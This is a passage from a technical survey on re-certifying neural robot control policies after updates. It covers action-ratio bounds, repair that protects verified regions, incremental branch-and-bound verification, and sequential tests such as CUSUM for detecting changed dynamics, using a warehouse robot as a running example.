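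A one-step condition also doesn't cover temporal properties in general. It can express "never enter a hole" but not "eventually reach the goal". The reward of 0.90 in the table means that one of the ten SafeAdapt networks stopped reaching the goal on the original lake, although it stayed out of the holes. That network would have lost a certificate for reaching the goal safely. To cover safety conditions that span several steps, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a program that overrides unsafe actions as the robot runs. But building a shield usually requires a model of the environment.

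### Limiting how much more often an action occurs

Limiting a policy's action probabilities can preserve the guarantee for any temporal property with a bounded horizon, without labels. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses sampling to bound the probability that an initial policy violates the property. It then allows a new policy to take any action in any state at most $\alpha$ times as often as the old one. With $\alpha = 1.05$, a robot that used to brake late at 20% of crossings may do so at up to 21%.

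To see what this implies for whole missions, take one particular run $\tau$ with $T$ actions. Its probability is the product of the probability of its starting state, the probabilities of its actions and the probabilities of its transitions. If only the policy changes, everything except the actions cancels:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \leq \alpha^T.$$

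Adding up the probabilities of all runs that violate the property gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{violation}) \leq \alpha^T\,P_{\text{old}}(\text{violation}).$$

The bound contains no transition probabilities, so it holds even without a model of the environment. But it grows exponentially with episode length.

The warehouse robot violates its property with probability 0.039. If it makes one decision per crossing, a ratio of 1.05 multiplies this by $1.05^{20}$, about 2.65, giving a bound of 0.104. The certified satisfaction probability falls to 0.896, below the required 0.95. The total-variation bound is even looser for this change, allowing a violation probability of about 0.66, because it adds to the old probability instead of multiplying it. The ratio can be at most about 1.012 to meet the requirement, or about 1.0012 if the robot makes ten decisions per crossing.

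Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the original policy gave an upper bound of 0.009 on its violation probability. To keep the exponent small, they had the robot make decisions a tenth as often and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21. Whenever a faster policy exceeded the allowed ratio, the program replaced its action distribution with the nearest permitted one, which took milliseconds. At a ratio of 1.12, the proven bound on the new policy's violation probability was 0.1, and the robot reached its goal 2.1% sooner. At about 1.25, the bound reached 1 and was useless. Throughout this range, 1,000 test runs at each setting implied a violation probability of at most about 0.025. For a policy trained with the ratio limit in place, this figure was the same even at a ratio of 100.

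The bound is so loose because it assumes that every action in a violating run became more likely by the full factor. A collision usually depends on one or two choices, and since probabilities add up to 1, some other actions must have become less likely.

The same formula covers changed dynamics if the ratio also includes the transition probabilities. If the slip probability rises from 0.10 to 0.105, the ratio is again 1.05 and the bound on violations is again 0.104, although the true value is only 0.041. If a transition that was impossible becomes possible, the ratio is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

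SafeAdapt and the ratio limit suit different policies. The ratio limit would forbid any change to a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, because such a policy gives every other action probability zero. Cloete and colleagues' method therefore requires a policy with some randomness, preferably a lot.

### Repairing failures without breaking what works

Engineers sometimes update a policy because it fails in some situations, and the repair may cause failures in others. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called ISAR. ISAR divides the possible starting states into regions, runs a verifier on each one, and protects those that pass. It also samples 100 starting states per region and simulates a run from each to find the regions that need repair.

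Each run gets a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and larger the more comfortably it does so. ISAR then tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s\in F}\rho(s) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{s\in G}\log \rho(s),$$

where $F$ contains the failing samples from the region under repair and $G$ the samples from protected regions. The logarithm acts as a barrier, since it falls steeply as a protected run comes close to failing. The search uses simulated annealing: it changes the weights at random, keeps improvements, and sometimes keeps a change for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck, though less and less often as the search goes on. It rejects any change that makes a protected sample fail. Repaired regions join the protected ones, and at the end the verifier checks every region again.

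In one test case, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Of the 2,000 regions in this case, 896 contained failures, and ISAR repaired 730 of them (81.4%). In the other, a car had to climb out of a valley within 110 seconds, and ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions (23.5%). Every region that passed verification before the repair also passed after it.

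"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "verified". A region is repaired if none of its 100 sampled starting states still fails, but the search used those same samples to adjust the weights, so they are not an independent test. The number of verified regions rose from 366 to 469 for the car, but only from 141 to 173 for the underwater vehicle.

ISAR also gives no guarantee in advance. The search uses only samples to protect the verified regions, so the final verification is essential. Based on the average times that Lu and colleagues report, verifying all regions once takes about 3 hours on 40 processors for the underwater vehicle and 12 hours for the car. That is reasonable for an occasional repair but not for a robot that learns every day.

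Lu and colleagues repeated the search without protection to see how protection affected repairs. For the underwater vehicle, the unprotected search repaired the same number of regions as the protected one but broke 9 verified regions. For the car, it repaired 36.1% of the failing regions, compared with 23.5% with protection, but broke 29 of the 366 verified ones.

### What a small region costs

The loss can be much larger for methods that fix a box of weights in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a network to recognise one pair of handwritten digits, computed the largest box they could find, and then trained the network on a second pair while keeping its weights inside the box. Accuracy on the second pair was only 0.20.

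They trace this partly to the slack in interval bounds. A range in an early layer widens in every later one, so the search lets early layers change very little and, in deep networks, effectively freezes them. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness, because the search can enlarge a box by giving more room to weights that hardly affect the output while the weights that the next task needs stay fixed. The boxes that worked best for the second task appeared early in the search, long before the largest ones.

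Their most effective remedy is to shape the box using a small amount of data from the next task, which helps identify the weights that task will need. This raised average accuracy on the second pair to 0.73, compared with 0.39 at best with data from the first pair alone, though results varied widely between runs in both cases. The extra data don't weaken the guarantee, because they affect only the box's shape and the program still certifies the whole box. A warehouse operator who knows that the robot will soon serve a loading bay could record some runs there before computing the box.

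Another remedy is to keep some data from the old tasks and, when learning stalls, compute a new box around the current weights. This should also work for SafeAdapt as long as the environment doesn't change, since the list of safe actions remains valid and the current network is already safe. Computing time is a smaller concern. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the box and 15 seconds with elastic weight consolidation.

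SafeAdapt's own experiments show a milder loss, but they use small grids. On an 8×8 lake, SafeAdapt solved the new task in 88% of runs, while elastic weight consolidation and unrestricted training always solved it. After adapting, however, elastic weight consolidation was still safe on the original task in only 12% of runs, and unrestricted training in none. Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every grid size and suggest that larger grids may benefit from a larger network. They also warn that interval bounds may become more conservative as networks grow, so a larger network could have a smaller box. Tighter ways of bounding the scores exist, but they require more computation.

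The box may not contain a policy that is good at the new task. If it doesn't, the engineer has to let the network leave the box and verify the new policy, though branch-and-bound verifiers can reuse part of the old proof.

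## Re-verifying an updated neural policy by reusing the old proof

A policy that leaves its certified box needs a new proof. Proofs about neural networks usually concern one decision at a time, showing that a condition on the outputs holds for every input in a region. For the warehouse robot, the property might be "whenever an obstacle is less than one metre away, the braking output is at least 0.8". A complete verifier either proves the property or finds an input in the region that violates it. Such a proof establishes much less than "no collision in 20 crossings", but it is the part that a change to the network invalidates, and much of the old work can be reused.

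### How branch and bound proves a property

Most verifiers target networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A very small network of this kind has one input and two neurons:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -2x).$$

Suppose the output must stay between −2 and 12 for every input between −5 and 3, ranges taken from an example in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021). The verifier first bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 10, so their sum lies between 0 and 13. This bound is too loose to prove the property, since 13 exceeds the limit of 12. The true maximum is 10, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, but bounding each neuron separately doesn't account for this.

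The verifier therefore splits the inputs at −1 and bounds each part again. This method is called branch and bound, and the splits form a tree. The table shows the tree for the original network and for an update that changes the −2 weight to −2.1.

| Part of the tree | Inputs | Output bound before the update | Output bound after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −5 to 3 | 0 to 13, undecided | 0 to 13.5, undecided |
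| Left leaf | −5 to −1 | 2 to 10, proved | 2.1 to 10.5, proved |
| Right leaf | −1 to 3 | 0 to 5, proved | 0 to 5.1, proved |

Splitting the inputs works when there are few of them. For networks that take images, verifiers usually split on a neuron instead. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative, and the other assumes that it isn't. The neuron is linear within each branch, so the bounds become tighter. Splitting on $n$ neurons can produce up to $2^n$ branches, and the time a proof takes depends heavily on which neurons the verifier splits first.

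An update normally forces the verifier to start again because it computed every bound in the tree from the old weights. In the example, this takes three computations. But the split at −1 still works, so a verifier that started from the two leaves would need only two.

### Keeping the tree

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool that starts from this shortcut and is built on existing branch-and-bound verifiers. IVAN stores the tree from the old proof and computes bounds for the new network at the tree's leaves. The leaves cover every possible input whatever the weights are, so the result is sound even if the update was large. If the bounds at a leaf don't prove the property, IVAN splits that leaf further. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one, since the tree refers to individual neurons.

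Starting from the old leaves also means inheriting the old proof's mistakes. Some splits barely tighten the bounds and only double the work below them. IVAN measures the usefulness of a split as the smaller of the improvements in its two branches:

$$I = \min(LB_{\text{left}} - LB_{\text{parent}},\; LB_{\text{right}} - LB_{\text{parent}}),$$

where $LB$ is the lower bound on how comfortably the output satisfies the property. If $I$ is below a threshold $\theta$, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the subtree under the branch whose bound was closer to the parent's and discards the other. In an example with four neurons, the original proof took nine bound computations. Reusing all the leaves took five, and removing one poor split first reduced this to three.

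IVAN also changes the order of any further splits. It scores each neuron by a weighted average of the verifier's usual score and the mean improvement from splitting that neuron in the old proof, minus $\theta$. This moves a neuron up the order if splitting it helped before, and down if it didn't.

Ugare and colleagues report geometric mean speedups of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS-XU networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The largest gains came on hard properties. In one case, pruning reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy properties took slightly longer than before, but they account for little of the total time.

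These updates were quantisations, which store each weight with fewer bits. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. The table gives IVAN's speedup over verifying from scratch, so a value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Image classifier | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
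| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 10%, reuse slowed verification for four of the five networks because the old tree no longer suited the new weights. The benefit also shrank for the ACAS-XU networks, where reuse cut total time by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights but only 3.1 with 8-bit weights. None of these updates came from further training, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much reuse would speed up re-verification of a retrained robot policy.

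For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large an update the old tree can absorb without any new splits. The total change $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, may be at most

$$\delta \leq \frac{|LB|}{\|C\|\,\eta},$$

where $LB$ is the worst bound over the leaves, $C$ contains the coefficients of the outputs in the property, and $\eta$ is the largest possible size of the signal entering the last layer. With a bound of 2, a single output with coefficient 1 and signals no larger than 40, the weights may change by 0.05 in total. The bound plays the same part here as the margin does for a whole mission. A policy with near-ties between its actions has very little of it.

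### What has improved on IVAN

Later tools are mostly faster at rejecting bad updates. *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks* (Tang, 2024) presents I-IVAN, which first checks the parts of the tree where the original network broke the property and reuses information from the old bound computations. It was up to 7.71 times faster than IVAN. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same ordering in a different type of solver. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver starts searching for a new one in the same leaf.

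*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which ranks all the leaves by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. A leaf ranks higher if its bound was worse or if it lies deeper in the tree, where the bounds are tighter and a failure is more likely to be real. On 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or quantised networks, Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN for 14 of the 15 networks. On one heavily pruned network, Olive was about 35 times faster than plain branch and bound, while IVAN was 2.3 times faster.

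Nearly all of this advantage comes from properties that the new network violates. When the property holds, the verifier must check every leaf regardless of order, so Olive takes about as long as IVAN. For ten of the networks, IVAN also solved more of the problems that timed out under plain branch and bound than either version of Olive did. An engineer who expects most updates to pass therefore has little reason to prefer Olive, but Olive would suit a training process that produces many candidates and needs to discard the unsafe ones quickly.

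Verifiers that start from scratch have also improved. In the same tests, α,β-CROWN, a leading example, beat IVAN on one of the 15 networks but was barely faster than plain branch and bound on most of them.

### Reusing the bounds between layers

Many verifiers pass bounds through the network one layer at a time, and these bounds can be reused as well as the tree. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store the bounds for each layer. If a later check shows that the signals at some layer still lie within the stored bounds, and the layers after it haven't changed, the rest of the old proof still applies.

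Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, which feed three neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2),\quad n_2 = \max(0, -2x_1 + x_2),\quad n_3 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2).$$

A neuron in the next layer computes $n_4 = \max(0, 2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3)$. Simple interval bounds put $n_1$ and $n_2$ between 0 and 3, and $n_4$ between 0 and 12. The old proof showed that the output is safe for any $n_4$ in that range.

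Now the robot meets inputs up to 1.1. The interval bound on $n_4$ rises to 12.4, which is outside the stored range, so this bound is too loose to show that the old proof still applies. But $n_1$ and $n_2$ can't both be large, and an exact solver applied only to these two layers shows that $n_4$ never exceeds 6.2. The property therefore still holds, and the later layers don't need to be rechecked.

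A cruder check uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose both inputs used to lie between 1 and 2 and now lie between 0.99 and 2.01. Every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, so if the Lipschitz constant is 100, the output can move by at most 2. An old output range of 1 to 8 widens to −1 to 10, which still fits within a safe range of −10 to 10. This check takes almost no computation, but the constant for a large network is often so high that the widened range is useless.

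When fine-tuning changes the weights, Cheng and Yan check separately whether each new layer still maps the stored bounds before it into the stored bounds after it. These checks are small and can run in parallel. If a layer fails, the verifier computes wider bounds for that layer and carries them forward until they fit inside the stored ones again. In the worst case they never fit, and the whole network needs a new proof.

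Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a race track by camera. Whenever the camera produced images outside the recorded range, they widened the range and checked again, which took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time. After they fine-tuned the network, checking again took between 4.19% and 37.52% of the original time, counting only the slowest of the parts run in parallel. The experiment covered only four cases, and the property held in all of them. The proofs left out the convolutional layers, which process the image, because verifiers at the time couldn't handle the full network.

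### Checking while the network learns

A robot that learns during operation may need a new check every few seconds, so Wei and Liu combine several of these shortcuts. Their verifier keeps the old splits and replaces each weight with a small interval, as in the certified regions of weights described earlier. In the two-neuron example, letting the weight −2 range from −2.1 to −1.9 gives output bounds of 1.9 to 10.5 and 0 to 5.1 on the two leaves. Any update within that interval needs no new computation. SafeAdapt keeps the weights within their ranges, whereas Wei and Liu let them leave and then compute new intervals around the current values.

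The test network predicts human movement and has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. It learned from new data at each of 100 time steps. A full check took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing the splits reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding the intervals reduced it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, also storing the bounds up to that layer reduced the time to 0.12 seconds.

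The intervals were five times as wide as the largest change in a single step, a compromise because wider intervals stay valid longer but loosen the bounds. They reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. The shortcuts proved the property for about 93% of the inputs, but even the full check proved it for only about 94% and left the rest undecided. A certificate for the whole region requires a proof for every input, so a robot would have to switch to a fallback behaviour whenever its input fell in an undecided part.

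### Reusing conflicts when the property changes

Sometimes the network stays the same and the engineer asks a series of related questions about it, such as how much sensor noise it can tolerate. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the verification by storing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. For example, the verifier may have shown that no input in the region makes neuron 4 active and neuron 9 inactive while producing an unsafe output.

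A conflict remains valid when the question becomes stricter, with a smaller input region or a smaller set of unsafe outputs. If no counterexample exists for a given set of neuron states with up to 5% sensor noise, none exists with up to 3%, but a conflict found at 3% may not hold at 5%. The verifier passes the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that solves logical constraints, and the solver discards branches that contain a known conflict.

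In tests that searched for the largest tolerable disturbance to an image, this reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35x speedup. On a second task, which repeatedly split the input region, the average fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a 1.92x speedup.

Conflicts cannot be reused after the weights change, because the new weights may make a forbidden combination possible. IVAN avoids this problem by keeping only the list of cases and recomputing every bound. An engineer could still use IVAN for the first proof about the new network and conflicts for the stricter questions that follow.

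### From one decision to a whole mission

Even if the verifier has proved the braking property for the updated robot, the robot may still collide. Whether it stops in time depends on the floor, and where it stops determines the network's next input. A similar problem arose in aircraft collision avoidance. A 2022 study listed in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) found that a neural compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe once the analysis included the aircraft's movement.

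A closed-loop proof has to alternate between the policy and the dynamics. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the actions the network can take in them, and uses a model of the dynamics to bound the next states, which become the network's next inputs. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes, the verifier carries this set forward in time and checks whether it touches an unsafe state. For a robot that steers by camera, the verifier also needs a model of what the camera would show in each state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) mentions earlier work that used an image-generating network for this.

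Each step adds some slack, and later steps can magnify it. If one step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the width of the set and multiplies the existing width by at most $L$, then after $T$ steps from a known position the width is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With a slack of 1 millimetre and $L = 1.1$, the width is about 6 centimetres after 20 steps and 1,900 kilometres after 200. If the controller instead pulls the robot back towards its path, so that $L = 0.9$, the width never exceeds 1 centimetre. If the robot is not stable enough, a property that is easy to verify for one decision can therefore be impossible to verify for a whole mission.

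Another difficulty is that a reachable set includes every possible outcome, however unlikely. The warehouse robot can slip and collide at its first crossing, so its reachable set contains a collision, and the analysis would reject the robot even though it meets its requirement. For this robot, the network proof can only show that the policy brakes as intended at every crossing. The slip and collision probabilities have to come from the model of the floor.

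Certificate functions remove the need to propagate sets of states forward in time. A network verifier can check their single-step condition if the query includes the dynamics. The 491 queries in Elsaleh and colleagues' second test task were of this type. They came from training a Lyapunov function, a non-probabilistic relative of the supermartingale, for a simulated spacecraft that had to dock while avoiding unsafe states. After a policy update, an engineer can try the old certificate function first and search for a new one only if the condition fails.

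The engineer could also treat the time steps of a closed-loop proof like the layers of a network. If the old proof stored the reachable set $R_t$ for every step, the engineer could check separately for each $t$ that the new policy takes every state in $R_t$ to a state in $R_{t+1}$. Each check starts from an old set, so slack doesn't build up across steps. This would work only if the old sets had some margin, which the engineer could add when first certifying the robot.

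Tools for this kind of reuse seem much less developed than those for verifying single networks. Verisig, ReachNN*, Reach-SDP and OVERT are established closed-loop verification programs, but they were designed to analyse a given controller, not a sequence of updates. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, comes closer. It uses failed closed-loop checks to find where the controller needs correcting, builds the corrections into the controller, and verifies the result again. This automates repair and re-verification rather than reuse of the earlier proof.

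Language models can now write machine-checked proofs for ordinary software, which makes the code around a neural policy easier to re-prove. These proofs do not by themselves verify the policy.

For small updates, the engineer may be able to avoid the closed-loop problem by comparing the two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* gives a method for proving that a pruned or retrained network is equivalent to the original, and examines which forms of equivalence are practical to prove this way. If the engineer can prove that both policies take the same action in every state the robot can reach, and the dynamics haven't changed since certification, the old certificate stays valid without new analysis of behavior over time. If the policies differ in a few states, the engineer only has to weigh the consequences of those differences against the margin.

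## Testing whether the environment's dynamics have changed

Reusing an old proof makes sense only if the environment still behaves as the proof describes. Engineers know when they have retrained a policy, but they may not know when the environment has changed, for example when a floor has become more slippery. They can detect such changes with a sequential test, which checks after every transition whether the robot's record of states and actions still fits the certified dynamics and raises an alarm if it does not.

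Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The mean time to false alarm is the average number of observations before the test raises an alarm although nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. Making the test more sensitive shortens the detection delay but also makes false alarms more frequent.

### A running sum of evidence

The standard test is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It needs two models, one of the certified dynamics and one of the dynamics after a change. Each transition adds to a running sum the logarithm of how much likelier that transition is under the second model than under the first:

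$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s_n \mid s_{n-1}, a_{n-1})}{p_{\text{old}}(s_n \mid s_{n-1}, a_{n-1})}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The test raises an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold. Without the reset at zero, months of normal operation would push the sum far below zero, and after a real change it would have to rise all the way back before it could trigger an alarm.

Suppose the warehouse robot's slip probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.15, and the engineer has built the test for exactly this change. Each slip adds $\ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.405$ to the sum, and each crossing without a slip subtracts 0.057. On the old floor these steps average out to a fall of 0.011 per crossing, so the sum stays near zero. On the new floor they average out to a rise of

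$$I = 0.15\,\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} + 0.85\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.0122.$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old dynamics, a measure of how much evidence one observation gives. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the classical theory of CUSUM to transitions. To hold the mean time to false alarm at $\eta$ observations, they set the threshold to $\ln\eta$, and the delay is then approximately

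$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \eta}{I}.$$

When false alarms are rare, no other test with the same mean time to false alarm has a noticeably shorter worst-case delay.

If the warehouse operator accepts one false alarm per 200,000 crossings, or 10,000 missions, the threshold is 12.2. The delay is 12.2 / 0.0122, about 1,000 crossings or 50 missions. About three of those missions will end in a collision, compared with two on the old floor. Because the delay depends only on the logarithm of $\eta$, making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by nine missions.

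The figure of 50 missions is conservative. A threshold of $\ln\eta$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\eta$, but for a change this small the actual time is about 100 times longer. A finer approximation suggests that a threshold of 7.5 would keep false alarms to one per 200,000 crossings and cut the detection delay to around 550 crossings. An engineer can check the false-alarm rate by simulating the unchanged robot.

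The size of the change affects the delay much more than the false-alarm rate does. The table applies the formula to other slip probabilities, with a separate test for each.

| New slip probability | Satisfaction probability | Delay in missions | Extra failed missions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.953 | 290 | 2.2 |
| 0.13 | 0.949 | 132 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.942 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.923 | 14 | 0.5 |

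Small changes cause more total harm before the alarm than large ones. Halving a small change halves the harm per mission but roughly quadruples the delay, because $I$ grows with the square of the change.

The engineer doesn't know the new slip probability in advance and has to choose one to test for. The sum in a test built for 0.15 rises on average only if the actual slip probability exceeds about 0.124. Below that, the test will rarely raise an alarm. This happens to suit the warehouse, where the robot meets its requirement up to a slip probability of 0.128, so harmless changes mostly don't trigger an alarm and harmful ones eventually do. But the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that the dynamics are the same as at certification.

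Tests on mission outcomes detect changes much more slowly than tests on individual state transitions. With the same one false alarm per 10,000 missions, the formula gives a delay of about 2,200 missions for a test that records only whether each mission ended in a collision. The ratio compares next states for a given state and action, so retraining the policy doesn't by itself cause an alarm. It can cause one if the test simply counts slips per crossing, because an update that makes the robot brake later and slip more often raises the count even though the floor is the same.

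### Interval estimates that conflict with the prior

CUSUM requires a guess at the new dynamics, and it doesn't estimate the new slip probability after an alarm. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that estimates the new value without such a guess. The method keeps an interval for each uncertain transition probability, and a model checker can use these intervals to compute an interval for the satisfaction probability.

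The interval comes from a Bayesian estimate with a deliberately vague prior. The engineer states a range for the probability, say 0.2 to 0.4, and a range for how many imaginary observations that belief is worth, say 10 to 300. The program computes the lowest and highest estimates that any prior in these ranges would give. After 150 successes in 500 observations, for instance, the lowest estimate is

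$$\frac{300 \times 0.2 + 150}{300 + 500} \approx 0.26,$$

and the highest, with 0.4 in place of 0.2, is about 0.34.

As long as the observed frequency lies inside the prior range, more data make the interval narrower. If the frequency leaves the range by an amount $\Delta$, weak and strong priors begin to disagree, and the width gains the extra term

$$\frac{\Delta\, n\,(n_{\max} - n_{\min})}{(n_{\min} + n)(n_{\max} + n)},$$

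where $n$ is the number of observations and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the limits on the imaginary ones. The interval stops shrinking and starts to grow, and this triggers a fuller analysis. Checking the width takes a fixed, negligible amount of time per observation.

The fuller analysis estimates when the change occurred. For each candidate position in the record, the program splits the record in two, uses the observed frequency in each part as that part's probability, and computes the likelihood of the whole record. It then samples positions at random in proportion to this likelihood. The average of the sampled positions is the estimated time of the change, and the range of frequencies after those positions becomes the new prior range. The program then recalculates its estimates from the change onwards. In the tests, this took less than a second.

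Zhao and colleagues tried the method on nine simulated sequences, all with the prior ranges above and a true probability that started at 0.3.

| Change in the true probability | Trigger | Estimated time of the change |
|---|---|---|
| To 0.7 at observation 500 | 690 | 504 |
| To 0.5 at 500 | 976 | 492 |
| To 0.4 at 500 | None | – |
| To 0.7 at 500, back to 0.3 at 900 | 623 and 1,358 | 499 and 896 |
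| To 0.7 at 500, back to 0.3 at 600 | None | – |
| Rising to 0.7 between 500 and 600 | 750 | 544 |
| Rising to 0.7 between 500 and 900 | 1,003 | 651 |
| To 0.7 at 100 | 131 | 93 |
| No change | None | – |

The method locates sudden changes very well once it notices them, but noticing can take a long time. The reason is simple arithmetic. The trigger compares the prior range with the frequency over the whole record, so old observations dilute the new ones. If the probability changes from $a$ to $b$ after $x$ observations and the upper end of the range is $u$, the frequency reaches $u$ after about

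$$x\,\frac{u - a}{b - u}$$

further observations. This predicts triggers at 667, 1,000 and 133 for the three single jumps that the method caught, close to the actual 690, 976 and 131. It also explains the missed jump to 0.4. The average of 0.3 and 0.4 can't exceed 0.4, except by luck.

The delay therefore grows with the length of the record. If the warehouse robot had made 10,000 crossings under a prior range of 0.08 to 0.12, a jump to 0.15 would go unnoticed for about 6,700 more crossings, or 333 missions. CUSUM's delay doesn't grow this way because its statistic resets at zero.

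Zhao and colleagues address this with a sliding window that discards old observations. With a window of 500, the method detected the jump to 0.4 at observation 924. Even this detection needed some luck, because 0.4 lies exactly on the edge of the prior range. With narrower prior ranges (a probability of 0.25 to 0.35 and a strength equivalent to 5 to 150 observations), it detected the brief jump between observations 500 and 600 but not the return to 0.3.

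The method raised four false alarms on the sequence without a change when the window and the narrower ranges were used together. In a window of 500, chance alone moves the frequency by about 0.02, so over time it can easily cross a limit only 0.05 away. The interval still contained the true probability almost all the time, so the alarms did little harm to the estimate. But each one could trigger an unnecessary re-verification. The method has no formula linking its settings to the mean time to false alarm, so an engineer would have to find suitable settings by simulation.

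The last test simulated an underwater vehicle on a survey mission, whose active sensor had to make at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres. At 300 seconds, the sensor's rate dropped from 6 to 2 measurements per second. The method detected the change at 358 seconds and estimated that it had occurred at 299. With the new interval, the model checker PRISM-PSY found that the vehicle no longer met the requirement, so the controller had to switch to another sensor configuration. Knowing when the change occurred also meant that the vehicle could go back and resurvey the stretch it had covered with too few measurements.

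### When nobody can write down the dynamics

A slip is a single yes-or-no event, but many robots have continuous states with dozens of dimensions. CUSUM requires the probability of each next state, which engineers can't write down for these robots. One alternative is to compare recent transitions directly with those recorded at certification time.

Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022), in *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, do this with a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two observations are, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. The test compares a buffer of recent observations with a reference set by computing

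$$D^2 = \overline{k(\text{recent}, \text{recent})} + \overline{k(\text{reference}, \text{reference})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{recent}, \text{reference})},$$

where each bar denotes an average over all pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, $D$ is close to zero. The test subtracts a constant from $D$, so that the result is negative on average when nothing has changed, and accumulates it in the same way as CUSUM.

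Each observation here is a pair of consecutive states. Single states wouldn't be enough, because different dynamics can produce the same long-run mix of states. For example, two robots may both slip at 10% of crossings, even though one robot's slips are independent and the other's come in bursts, with one slip making another more likely.

The pairs also depend on the policy. An update that sends the robot through different states changes the distribution of pairs even if the floor is the same, so the team has to record a new reference set after each update or expect an alarm.

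Successive states of a robot depend on each other, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply. The proofs instead require the robot to forget its past at a steady rate. Formally, there must be a number of steps $l$, a constant $\lambda > 0$ and a distribution $\phi$ such that

$$P^{\,l}(x, \cdot) \geq \lambda\,\phi(\cdot) \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

where $P^{\,l}(x,\cdot)$ is the distribution of the state $l$ steps after $x$. This is called Doeblin's condition. Wherever the robot starts, some fixed part of its future looks the same. A robot that can get permanently stuck in either of two halves of a building violates the condition, because its starting point matters for ever. Both the old and the new dynamics must satisfy it.

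Under this condition, the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows at most in proportion to it. The delay is therefore at most proportional to the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as with CUSUM. But the bound is loose. With a buffer of 50 steps and the most favourable values for everything else, guaranteeing a mean of 200,000 steps between false alarms gives a delay bound of almost 70,000 steps. The test reacted much faster in simulations of a four-dimensional system, where the statistic rose soon after the noise doubled in variance or shifted in mean. However, Chen and colleagues set the subtracted constant by trial on unchanged data, and an engineer would probably have to set the threshold the same way.

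A related test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models*, processes the observations in separate blocks instead of overlapping ones. For blocks of 50, this cuts computation by a factor of roughly 50. In their simulations, it also shortened the detection delay at the same rate of false alarms. They extend the guarantees to systems whose true state can be observed only through noisy sensors, as is normal for a robot.

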